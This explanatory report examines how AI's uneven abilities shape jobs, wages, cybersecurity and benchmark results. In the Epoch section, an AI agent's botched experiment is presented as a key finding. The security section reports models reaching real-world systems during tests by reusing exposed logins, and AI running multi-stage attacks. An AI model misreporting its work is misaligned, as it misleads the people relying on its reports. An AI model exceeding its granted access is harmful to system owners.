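To test their model, Demirer and colleagues combined a US government list of tasks in more than 850 occupations with Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. The government list doesn't give the order of the tasks, so they used a language model to sequence them. They also used a dataset in which practitioners had listed the steps of business processes in order.

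Steps that people do with AI tend to be next to each other. The average run of consecutive AI steps is 1.45 in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Most runs are therefore a single step, but both averages are higher than random arrangements would produce. When similar tasks appear in different occupations, a task is about 5 percentage points more likely to be done with AI in occupations where the task next to it is done with AI. That difference is sizeable, since people use AI for only 13% of the listed tasks.

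The evidence on scattered steps is mixed. Among business processes with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where these steps were more scattered used AI less. Demirer and colleagues found no clear effect in occupations. They suggest this is because the true order of tasks there is unknown. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the result is supported only by a narrow set of office processes.

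These are all associations, and neighboring tasks could share some unmeasured feature that suits them to AI. The data also don't show whether anyone checked the work between steps, so they support the idea that AI use clusters but can't confirm that it does so because clustering reduces checking.

### Jobs that are hard to divide

Giving a person the step AI does badly works well only if the handover takes little time and effort. Often it doesn't, because the person has to find out what has happened so far.

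A lawyer might take six hours to write a contract, including one hour on difficult clauses that AI gets wrong. If AI drafts the rest, the lawyer needs an hour to understand its draft each time they take over. If the difficult clauses are all in one place, the lawyer takes over once and spends two hours instead of six. If the clauses are scattered and each depends on what the AI writes in between, the lawyer might have to take over five times, which would take six hours and save no time.

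Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board. A university could pay someone else much less to do it, but finding that person mid-lecture would cost more than it saved. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* describes the same trade-off for whole labor markets. Combining tasks in one job uses highly paid workers for simple work, but splitting them means each new worker must reconstruct what the last one did.

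AI can push this balance either way. It can summarize the state of a project, which makes work easier to hand over and favors narrower jobs. It can also take over the most skilled part of a task, which makes it cheaper for one person to hold a broad job. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

Some tasks are tied to so many parts of a business that a firm has to reorganize before it can automate them. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied how AT&T replaced its telephone operators with automatic switching. The machines could connect calls, but the operators' work was tied to many other parts of the company, and automatic switching was at first profitable only in larger markets. A task that AI does badly could delay automation in the same way, even if it seemed like a small part of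 the job.

### When partial automation raises pay

When AI takes over part of a job, the worker has more time for the rest. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study how this affects pay. They start from Kremer's idea that a job's output depends on the quality of each task, multiplied together. They drop his assumption that a worker's quality at each task is fixed, and let workers do a task better by spending more time on it.

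Imas explains the model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* A small example shows how it works. A worker has eight hours and four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 2, the same quality the worker achieves by spending two hours on each.

| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each other task | Output |
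|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2 × 2.67³ = 37.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2² × 4² = 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 2³ × 8 = 64 |
| 4 | none | 2⁴ = 16 |

Output quadruples when the machine takes over two of the worker's four tasks, even if it does them no better than the worker did, because the worker then does the other two twice as well. Automating just one task raises output even if the machine is worse at it than the worker was, as long as it is at least 42% as good.

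The example also shows why firms may automate several tasks at once. If renting a machine for one task costs as much as 23 units of output, a single machine lowers what the firm has left from 16 units to 14.9, but machines for two tasks raise it to 18. A manager who tested one machine at a time would conclude that automation doesn't pay.

Whether pay rises depends on what the worker still adds. If machines cost almost nothing to run, the firm's alternative to keeping the worker is to automate all four tasks. At a machine quality of 2, the worker raises output from 16 to 64, a gain of 48. Better machines first increase this gain and then destroy it:

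| Machine quality | Best output with the worker | Output of machines alone | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,744 | 2,401 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |

The worker becomes more valuable until the machine is about three-quarters as good as a person who spends all day on one task. After that, the worker's contribution falls quickly to zero. A comment on Imas's post makes the same point about white-collar workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns that wage effects are harder to predict once full automation becomes a credible alternative.

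This is a good explanation of how pay could rise while AI takes over most of a job, but the size of the effect depends on the example's generous assumption that a task done for eight hours is four times as good as one done for two. Many tasks don't work that way. An invoice, for example, is either correct or not. If extra time doesn't improve the remaining tasks, the firm gains only by giving each worker more cases or by employing fewer people.

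Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten, and customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm needs one worker. If lower prices lead customers to buy more than ten times as many, the firm hires. The same improvement in AI can therefore cause layoffs in one industry and hiring in another.

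### Radiologists and truck drivers

Radiology is the best-known test of whether AI has to master a whole job to replace people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than radiologists could. Hospitals still hire radiologists ten years later, even though US regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for the field, as Imas reports. The tools usually handle routine pattern recognition, while doctors keep the complex cases, the conversations with patients and the final judgment.

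This fits Gans and Goldfarb's model, in which AI makes the remaining tasks more important. But the number of approved tools doesn't show how much of the reading AI now does in hospitals, and people could also be staying in the job because a doctor has to take legal responsibility.

When AI speeds up part of a job, employment depends on how much demand for the work grows. Suppose radiologists spend half their time reading scans, and AI halves that time. Hospitals would then need 25% fewer radiologists for the same number of scans. Employment stays level if doctors order a third more scans, and grows if they order more than that. Knowing how well AI reads scans does little to help predict which will happen.

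Imas worries more about truck drivers, who number about 3 million in the US. Studies that count how many of a job's tasks AI can help with usually rate management consultants as far more exposed than truck drivers. But a long-haul driver mostly drives the truck safely from one place to another, while other people handle the loading and logistics. An AI that could drive the truck reliably would take over nearly the whole job.

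Firms also have more reason to pay for the last missing capability than for earlier ones. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of twenty tasks still needs a worker for the other nineteen, but spending the same amount to automate the only remaining task removes the entire wage bill. A single weakness can therefore protect a job for years and then become the most profitable one for the firm to fix.

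### What happens to wages when AI's weak spots improve

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) ask whether workers gain more when AI improves at what it does well or at what it does badly. In their model, each problem requires two kinds of knowledge, and AI is better than people at one and worse at the other. People and AI can both work on problems, and either can ask the other for help.

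When firms use people and AI together and the AI has some knowledge in the area where workers are stronger, workers always gain if AI improves at what it already does better than they do. Improving AI in the area where workers are stronger lowers their pay if people and AI can combine partial solutions, but it can raise their pay if one of them has to solve the whole problem alone.

Suppose a software project needs coding and an understanding of the customer. The difficulty of each part is a random number between 0 and 1, and a person or AI can do the part if their skill is at least as high as its difficulty. A person has a skill of 0.2 in coding and 0.6 in understanding the customer, while an AI has 0.9 and 0.3. Alone, the person completes 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of projects and the AI completes 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%.

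#### If partial solutions can be combined

The AI writes the code and the person works out what the customer wants, so together they complete 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of projects. In this case it is best for AIs to start the projects and ask the person for help when they fail. Ide and Talamàs show that a person's pay is then

pay = (1/c) × (T − A)/(1 − A)

Here c is the time a person takes to answer one request, A is the share of projects the AI completes alone, and T is the share that the two complete together. The fraction on the right is the chance that the person's help works. If c is half a day, the person answers two requests a day. The AI fails on 73% of projects and the person's help rescues 27% of all projects, so that help works 37% of the time and the person earns 0.74 of a completed project per day.

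If the AI's coding improves from 0.9 to 1, it asks fewer questions that the person can't help with, so help works 43% of the time and pay rises to 0.86. If it instead gets better at understanding customers, from 0.3 to 0.4, it asks fewer questions that the person could answer, so help works only 28% of the time and pay falls to 0.56.

#### If only complete solutions count

Now the person can help only by solving the entire project, which they rarely can. The two together complete 33% of projects, the sum of 12% and 27% minus the 6% that both could do. It is better for the person to start and ask the AI for help. Pay is then

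pay = T − c × (1 − P) × A

where P is the share of projects that the person completes alone, and the last term is the cost of renting the AI's time. The person earns 0.21. If the AI's understanding of customers improves to 0.4, pay rises to 0.24, because the person now gets more useful help.

| AI's coding | AI's understanding of customers | Pay if partial solutions combine | Pay if only complete solutions count |
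|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The last two rows compare the most jagged AI with one that is perfect at everything. Workers earn more than twice as much with the jagged AI when partial solutions combine, but less than half as much when they don't. People who want AI companies to leave some weaknesses unfixed to help workers are therefore assuming that people and AI can combine their knowledge well.

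The valley in the title appears as the AI's weaker skill improves. If its coding is perfect and partial solutions combine, pay falls from 1.20 to 0.34 as its understanding of customers rises from 0 to 0.6, the person's own level. Beyond that level, pay rises to 0.56, because the AI is now better than the person at everything and people benefit from its help. Even the lowest pay, 0.34, is nearly three times the 0.12 a person could earn without AI.

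#### How far the result can be trusted

Part of this good news comes from Ide and Talamàs's assumptions. They assume that machines are so abundant that human time is always the scarce resource, which in the example requires more than five machines per person. They also assume that there are always more problems worth solving and that the price of a solution never falls, so a person can always go back to working alone and earn 0.12. In an industry where customers want only a fixed number of projects, people would not always have that option, and pay or employment could fall below its level before AI.

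With a perfect AI, a person earns 0.56 partly because trying a project first and then asking for help uses only half as much machine time as having the AI do the project from the start. If helping took as much machine time as doing the work, the person would again earn only 0.12.

All people in the model have the same knowledge, so it can't show who gains and who loses. In reality, an AI that learned to understand customers would hurt the people who are paid for that skill and might help programmers who lack it. The model also assumes that all machines are identical and that competition ensures everyone earns what they add to output. Without that last assumption, a firm could keep more of the gains from AI for itself.

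The model also leaves out the possibility that AI makes people do worse, as the consultants did in 2023 on the case it got wrong. In both versions, a person with AI completes at least as many problems as a person without it, because a wrong answer never replaces a right one. When people can't recognize bad help, improving AI where it is weak could raise their output, and perhaps their pay, in a way the model doesn't capture.

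Ide and Talamàs also changed their conclusion as they developed the model. In the first version of the paper (2024), they concluded that progress on AI's weak side lowers total labor income, without the condition about partial solutions. The later result is more believable but harder to apply, because nobody knows how often people and AI can combine partial solutions at work. Ide and Talamàs note that studies of human-AI teams typically measure the team's overall performance and don't separate the two cases. A study could separate them by giving people and AI problems that neither can solve alone and counting how many they solve together.

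## Why one strong capability can be enough to do harm

The tasks that AI does badly can protect a worker's pay and hold back economic growth. They protect less against someone who uses AI to cause damage, because a process with many essential steps is much easier to break than to improve.

Jones makes this argument in the essay where he explains why growth will speed up slowly. If production needs every link in a chain, AI has to take over nearly all of them before output rises much, but an attacker can stop production by breaking one. He therefore thinks weak links may make AI's risks arrive sooner even though they delay its benefits. His example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which a malicious user could use to attack the financial system or a virology lab. In slides for a February talk, Jones also lists supply chains during the Covid pandemic and the ASML machines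 that chipmakers depend on as links whose failure is very costly.

### Gains and losses from the same formula

The growth formula shows how unequal the two effects are. Suppose software accounts for 2% of costs, σ is 0.3, and software's output changes to m times its old level while all other tasks stay the same. Total output then changes by a factor of

(0.98 + 0.02 × m^θ)^(1/θ), with θ ≈ −2.33

| Change in software's output | Change in total output |
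|---|---|
| Rises without limit | +0.9% |
| Doubles | +0.7% |
| Halves | −3.3% |
| Falls by 90% | −51% |
| Falls by 99% | −95% |

If an attack cut software's output by 90% for a single week, the country would lose about 1% of its annual output. That is slightly more than it would gain in a year from infinitely good software.

The exact losses are only illustrative. Jones and Tonetti chose σ to describe how firms adapt over years, and firms would have less time to adapt during an attack. But banks keep backups, and people can work on paper for a while and catch up on some of the delayed work afterwards. The gain from better software would also last, whereas most systems recover from an attack.

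### One opening or all of them

Someone attacking a computer system needs only one way in, while the defender has to close them all. A company that fixes 99% of 500 flaws still has five left. Defense is therefore a weak-link process, and attack is a strong-link one, at least when failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker.

An AI can help an attacker without being good at everything a skilled hacker does. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that an AI needs to excel at only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Events in the summer of 2026 support this. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

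Attackers can also check their results more easily than defenders can. Martin quotes Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who points out that an attack either works or doesn't, a clear signal that automated tools handle well. A defender often can't tell whether a measure has worked. Defenders also act on live systems, so a faulty repair can cause the outage they wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, so defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can.

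The danger also depends on how many people have the capability. Jones says in the slides that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare, and asks the audience to imagine everyone having them. AI could increase the danger without ever exceeding the best human experts, because it could make a rare skill available to people who want to cause damage, most of whom are not experts.

### More flaws, but how many more attacks?

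Software security is a good test of the argument because researchers publish the flaws they find and keep records of the ones attackers use. *100.000 CVEs* (2026), from KIberblick, a German site that covers AI, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 a day later, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

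Attackers have used only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck. The share was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity found a similar share, 14 out of 1,061, among flaws that people had discovered with AI. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), he concludes that the danger, though not imaginary, has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far.

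But the share of flaws that are exploited is a poor measure of the asymmetry. If AI finds many trivial flaws, the share falls even when attackers do as much damage as before, and a constant share of a growing total means more attacks. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. If 1.4% still applied to the 100,000 flaws in mid-November, about 1,400 would have been exploited, a considerable acceleration after June. That is uncertain, because 1.4% is also the first-half figure and may have changed since.

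Google's count has risen more clearly. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 vulnerabilities that were disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published flaws and their fixes, which can be easier than finding new flaws.

An AI agent built by a security company found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within a week. The discovery helped defenders, but publishing it also helped attackers target systems that had not yet been patched.

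Garrity's figures on speed are mixed. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, which he found to be in line with the two previous years. This count is better evidence against a surge than the 1.4%, because it doesn't shrink when researchers publish more trivial flaws.

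### Finding flaws is faster than repairing them

AI has quickly become better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its models to find and fix flaws in important software.

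The company's public dashboard shows what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source projects. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026). A mailing-list post hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the May figures for reports and repairs, and VulnCheck recorded the number of candidates in May.

| | May 22 | November 2 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
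| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The share of reported flaws with a repair doubled from 6% to 12%, so maintainers are responding to some reports. But the number of reported flaws without a repair tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Many of the reports are recent, and some of the remaining flaws will be repaired later.

VulnCheck's assessment is harsher. It counted 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the total number of candidates rose by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed rose by only 15.

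KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic reports 629 repairs and VulnCheck only 217. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list of findings, while Anthropic also counts repairs that maintainers released without replying to its report. The higher number is the better measure of repairs, but it still leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may help explain VulnCheck's tone.

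Both counts show a bottleneck in human review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. After the review, a maintainer still has to decide how serious the flaw is, write a repair and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Users then have to install the repair.

Skipping the review leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves. More than 3,200 of Anthropic's reports went directly to maintainers, in some cases because they had asked for unchecked findings. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but the two rates are not directly comparable because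 the firms also count genuine bugs that a maintainer may see no need to fix.

AI also judges the severity of flaws poorly. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. This weakness matters less for an attacker, who can try a flaw and see what it allows.

Repairs can be faster than this. KIberblick runs its own small AI search, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick checks every finding and supplies evidence before a maintainer sees it, but this takes time and limits how many flaws it can report.

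### Attacks have weak links too

An attack is usually a chain of steps. After getting into a network, an attacker may have to find the valuable systems, gain access to them and avoid notice until the damage is done. If an attack has six steps and an AI succeeds at each 70% of the time, the whole attack works only about 12% of the time. The chain also helps the defender, who may need to catch the attacker at only one step.

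One strong capability may not always be enough to do harm. An AI that is very good at finding security flaws adds little for an attacker who already knows of more flaws than they can use, but a great deal for one who has everything else and lacks only a way in. The same reasoning applies to Jones's virology lab, where breaking into a computer is only part of doing physical harm.

The protection that AI's weaknesses provide is shrinking, though. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reports a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best models can carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks without human help. The length of the cyber tasks they can do reliably has been doubling about every five months. People can also do the steps an AI does badly, as they do for firms in ordinary work.

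Defenders have the same tools, and sometimes get them first. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, describes similar worries in the 2000s, when programs that automated parts of hacking became widely available. Attackers used them, but serious defenders also used them to test their own systems. The greatest danger in such cases often comes before defenders have adapted. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) likewise expects a risky transition, after which AI will make software harder to attack than ever.

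Defenders can also shrink a program's attack surface, the parts that an outsider can reach, instead of racing to repair each flaw. If they remove an unnecessary feature, nobody needs to find the flaws in it. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes a project in which Claude examined 25 open-source programs for ways to do this. The security researcher Halvar Flake calls reducing the attack surface "the one thing that reliably works."

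Defenders also don't have to fix all 100,000 flaws with equal urgency. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends prioritizing flaws by evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected systems are and the likely effect on the business. If defenders could identify the 1.4% in advance, they would have about 1,400 urgent repairs in total, and each organization would have fewer because it uses only some of the affected software. But attackers choose which flaws to exploit partly based on what defenders leave unfixed, so the list can change.

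### Knowing how without judging why

Coey points out that an AI's uneven abilities can make it a dangerous tool, because an AI that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging a user's moral intent may help someone a human expert would turn away.

People's abilities are uneven too, but institutions have had a long time to adapt to human weaknesses. A laboratory can train and supervise its scientists, and a scientist who gets a suspicious request can ask why, check who is asking or tell a colleague. Coey worries that AI may be uneven in ways these institutions were not built to handle. For example, a model with expert knowledge may have very little information about the person it is helping.

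AI's strong technical knowledge determines how much help it could give, and its weaker judgment affects how often it gives that help to the wrong person. If a model refuses 99% of 10,000 dangerous requests, it still answers 100. A less knowledgeable model with the same judgment would do less harm, so as AI's knowledge improves, the same weakness in judgment can become more dangerous.

Better judgment of intent would help, but it may have a limit. A maintainer and a criminal can ask the same question about the same flaw, and the wording may not reveal which of them is asking. Companies can check users' identities or restrict who gets the most capable models, which relies on people and institutions to judge what the AI can't. These restrictions protect less once equally capable models are freely available.

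### How to tell whether the asymmetry is large

The asymmetry would look large if exploited flaws began to increase as fast as discovered ones, and if attackers regularly used new flaws before most users had installed patches. A series of serious attacks by people with little skill would be stronger evidence, if investigators could show that AI had supplied the missing step. It would also matter whether breaking one system stopped many others from working, since Jones's argument depends on the damage spreading along the chain.

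The harm would look small if discoveries of software flaws kept multiplying while successful attacks and their costs stayed level for several years. A shrinking backlog of unrepaired flaws would also suggest little harm, as long as users were installing the patches. As of September, according to Martin, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. That favors the smaller estimate of harm for now, but Garrity warns that attackers often exploit flaws months or years after they are disclosed.

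Counts of exploited flaws also don't measure how much damage each flaw does. A third of the exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026 were in software for managing websites, and a single flaw in a payment system could do more harm than all of them. Several quiet years would therefore be weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

Jones argues that large spending on safety can be worthwhile before such an event happens. If avoiding one death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. He suggests that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of US GDP, would be easy to justify. This calculation leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk, which is hard to estimate for a kind of attack that hasn't happened yet.

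## What tests of real work and economic data show

An attacker may need only one strong capability, but a client who pays for a floor plan needs the complete plan in a working file. Researchers have begun testing AI on complete paid projects like this. Their results help explain why AI that can prove famous theorems has so far had only modest effects on productivity and employment.

### The Remote Labor Index

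For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Most came from experienced freelancers on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The freelancers sold samples of their past work, along with the brief and any files they had needed. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours.

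An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a majority says yes. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but work could satisfy the checklist and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

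In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. For example, one video ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and one house looked different in each view. Many failures happened because the agents couldn't check their own work, particularly when checking it meant looking at it or playing it. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

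Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model an automation rate of 41.3%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had 17.9%.

Better models account for only part of the rise since 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, which built the index with Scale AI, reports results for newer models paired with better software for running them. Pass-or-fail scoring also exaggerates sudden changes, because if many projects are just short of acceptable, a moderately better model can make many of them acceptable at once. In 2025, evaluators who compared the agents with one another already saw steady improvement, even though nearly all the work failed.

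The 41.3% also covers only some kinds of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to a client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management, and work that nobody can judge right away, such as improving a website's search ranking. The person who wrote each brief had already done the job, so the brief contained everything the AI needed. In ordinary freelancing, finding out what the client wants can be a large part of the work.

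Still, a success rate of 41% can save a lot of labor when checking is quick. Suppose a client gives every 11.5-hour project to an AI first, spends half an hour checking the result and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. The expected human time per project is

0.5 + 0.587 × 11.5 = 7.3 hours

This saves 37% of the work. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, the same routine would have taken 11.7 hours, slightly longer than working without AI. The index's evaluators needed only 11 minutes on average, but they had a professional's version to compare with, which a real client wouldn't have. The saving would also be smaller if AI still succeeds mostly on the shorter projects.

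### Epoch's tests on its own work

Employees usually get less complete instructions than these freelancers did. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a test in February in which the Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from work there, mostly his own. The agents failed all three, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Hong and colleagues extended this to 11 tasks in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Each of six models got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each had one attempt and no human help.

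Epoch scored the work against the criteria it would use to judge an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. They did best at coding and data analysis, and worst at designing informative experiments, interpreting results and picking up a style from examples.

In a pilot experiment testing other models, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much text they could produce that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Perfect code and clear writing couldn't have made that finding valid. This is the kind of failure Kremer's O-ring theory describes, in which one weak link can spoil otherwise good work.

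The test's eleven tasks, all from one small research organization, can't represent office work in general. The test is also stricter than most jobs because it allows only one attempt, while a new employee gets comments on a draft and revises it. Epoch also removed the basic chart-making task from the test, and it now partly leaves that task to Fable 5.1. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has learned to do, the average score could stay low even as its staff hand over more of their work. The number of removed tasks would then be a better sign of progress than the score.

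### Why two-thirds of a rubric is not two-thirds of a job

All of the AI work in Epoch's October test would have needed revision or rejection. Such work can still score 65%, partly because the criteria differ in difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. If each counts as one item, the easy part earns as much credit as the hard one.

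Suppose a report normally takes 20 hours, and an AI draft meets 65% of the criteria. If those are the easier criteria, meeting them might normally take only 8 of the 20 hours. A person who spends 3 hours finding the draft's faults and 12 hours fixing them saves 5 hours, or 25%. If finding the faults took 8 hours, the draft would save nothing.

A model can also score high on average while fully completing few tasks. On a benchmark of legal work, Anthropic's Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but met every criterion in only 16.9% of the tasks, according to a Hacker News user's summary of the model's system card. The rate would be about the same if each task had 21 criteria and the model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each one (0.92²¹ ≈ 17%). A few missed criteria may be harmless in a long memo, but a lawyer still has to read the memo to check whether they are.

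A rubric may also miss what people notice when they look at the whole work. In Anthropic's comparison on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Claude Opus 5.5 met 61.2% of the criteria and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met 61.8%. But in head-to-head comparisons, Opus had an Elo rating of 1800 and Gemini had 1611. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Opus's work about three times out of four.

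Some tests report both partial and complete success. EvalScope's *AutomationBench* describes 600 tasks in simulated business software, scored by the share of checks the AI passes and by the share of tasks in which it passes every check. The first score is a better guide to how much AI can help a person supervising it, and the second to how much it can do alone. The two scores correspond roughly to the two sides of the argument about jaggedness.

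### Why AI scores higher on questions than on jobs

By September, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, while the best Remote Labor Index score in Anthropic's comparison, excluding Fable 5.2's, would have been about 21%. From one model to the next, progress on questions can also differ greatly from progress on whole projects. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, is a useful comparison because Anthropic lists scores on both it and the Remote Labor Index for the same four models.

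| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |

The four models' exam scores were poor predictors of how many freelance projects they completed. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the exam score rose by about an eighth while the automation rate more than doubled. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest exam score of the four but completed more projects than Fable 5.1.

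Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can make AI look more useful than it is. People often design benchmarks to compare new models with old ones rather than with workers. Benchmarks also favor tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

Task length probably contributes too. An exam question contains the information needed to answer it and requires only one answer. A freelance project can require dozens of decisions, so occasional mistakes add up even if an AI is equally good at every part of the work.

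A low automation rate therefore doesn't prove jaggedness. The pattern of failures is better evidence. In 2025 the agents matched professionals at some sound editing and chart work but often failed at architecture and games. Both explanations may be right, but they have different remedies. An AI that makes occasional mistakes needs a way to catch them, while one that can't judge a drawing needs a new skill.

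### Many people use AI, but few use it every day

Tests measure what AI can do when given a task, but its economic effects also depend on how often people use it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that people have adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer, the internet or any other technology with comparable data.

Most workers still use AI lightly. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said in the third quarter that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau survey data showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

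These numbers are compatible, since many small firms may not use AI while large employers do, and Gallup's 53% includes people who used AI only a few times in the year. Given these numbers, slow adoption could explain modest effects. But regular use is growing quickly, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled.

Adoption doesn't guarantee higher profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. If firms only had to start using AI to benefit from it, this share should have risen along with use. But the measure counts tiny and huge effects equally, so it can't show whether companies that already benefited are benefiting more. AI could also raise productivity without raising profits, if competitors with the same tools force a firm to lower its prices.

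### Productivity and jobs

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026). This is at the low end of the range over the past two years and close to the average since the late 1940s. It rules out a large acceleration so far, but AI could still have made a smaller contribution. For example, growth might have been only 1.6% without AI, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

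The labor market looks weak but not transformed. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0%, with hiring stalled. Mass unemployment has not arrived, but this doesn't yet refute Dario Amodei's warning, cited in Chicago Booth Review, that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years, because that period hasn't ended.

AI's effect looks small when measured by layoffs. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off more than a million people a month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when it was the reason.

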